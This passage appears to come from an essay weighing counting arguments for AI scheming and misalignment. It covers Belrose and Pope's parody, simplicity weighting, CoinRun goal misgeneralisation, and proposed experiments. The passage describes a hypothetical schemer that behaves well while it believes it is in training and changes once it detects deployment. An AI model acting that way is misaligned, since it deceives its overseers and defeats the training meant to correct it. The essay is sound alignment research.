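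Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network that adds two four-digit numbers can be given 100 million different sums, and each has 19,999 possible answers. In the experiment they cite, the network trained on 992 of these sums. Almost all the functions that get those 992 right do very badly on the rest. If training picked one of these functions uniformly at random, the network would get about one new sum in 19,999 right, but real networks do far better.

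Networks can learn functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained such networks, which were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training produced a network with weights quite close to those of the failing networks, but it got 98.5% of new cases right. So training does not sample uniformly from the solutions that fit.

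The no-free-lunch theorem also gives the one-in-19,999 figure for a task with 19,999 possible labels. The theorem fixes the learner's guesses and gives every possible truth equal weight, while the counting argument fixes the truth and gives equal weight to every guess that fits the data. Both compare a fixed list of labels with a uniformly random one. Neither average predicts how a real learner performs, because real problems and trained networks are not drawn uniformly at random.

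In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the two arguments directly and adds the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare to have evolved. Gyges also cites van Rooij and colleagues, who argued in a 2024 paper that learning from data cannot feasibly produce human-like intelligence, partly because a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. People have used large numbers of possibilities to argue both that AI cannot work and that it will be dangerous. Each conclusion depends on how likely the possibilities are.

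Equal weighting also gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. The chance of a perfect driver is one in 256 if each of the van's 256 policies has the same weight, but one in two if "perfect" and "not perfect" are weighted equally.

### Weighing the policies instead

In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, some defenders of counting arguments give up the uniform weighting. They propose weighting possible goals by simplicity, or counting parameter settings instead of functions. A simple function corresponds to many more parameter settings than a complicated one, so this count predicts that networks will generalise, and the parody no longer applies. These defenders maintain that most of the weight would still fall on goals that people do not want, because what people want is not especially simple.

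A critic in the same discussion asks what counting the goals that fit the training data adds if simplicity determines which one is learned. The critic's example is CoinRun. When 2% of the coins were moved in training, the agents learned to go for the coin, although a huge number of strange rules also fit those levels. Going for the coin was presumably simpler than those rules. I think this is a good objection to the claim that a system will learn the wrong goal just because many goals fit. But it leaves open which goal is simplest, and when the coin never moved in training, the agents learned to run to the wall.

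The defenders' other answer is specific to scheming. Moving the coin in training penalises an agent that runs to the wall, but a schemer would collect the coin for as long as it believed it was in training, so more varied levels might not remove its bad goal. This differs from CoinRun, but the argument assumes a system that already plans in this way. Belrose and Pope put the chance that such systems will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, partly because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing a subtle sign that it was no longer in training.

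To make the case for danger, defenders would need a weighting that matches what training does, and would have to show that much of the weight falls on harmful behaviour, not just unintended behaviour. A van that takes one slow turn and a van that drives into the river each count as one of the 255 imperfect policies. To make the case for scheming, defenders would also need evidence that training produces long-term goals and the planning to pursue them.

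To support a figure as low as 0.1%, Belrose and Pope would need to show more than that networks do well on new examples of the same kind. The unseen sums resembled the training sums, and only one rule for adding them was correct. In CoinRun, two sensible rules fitted all the training levels, and the network learned the unintended one. Belrose and Pope would need evidence about which rule networks learn when more than one fits the training data, including in systems capable of scheming.

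Experiments could replace some of the assumed weights with measured ones. Researchers could train many copies of a system from different random initialisations, put them in situations that training had left open, and record how many behaved harmfully. Langosco and colleagues did something like this on a small scale, and their agents misgeneralised consistently across several initialisations. The agents' tendency to go for the wall was therefore not just an accident of one run, though a different network or training method might produce agents that go for the coin.
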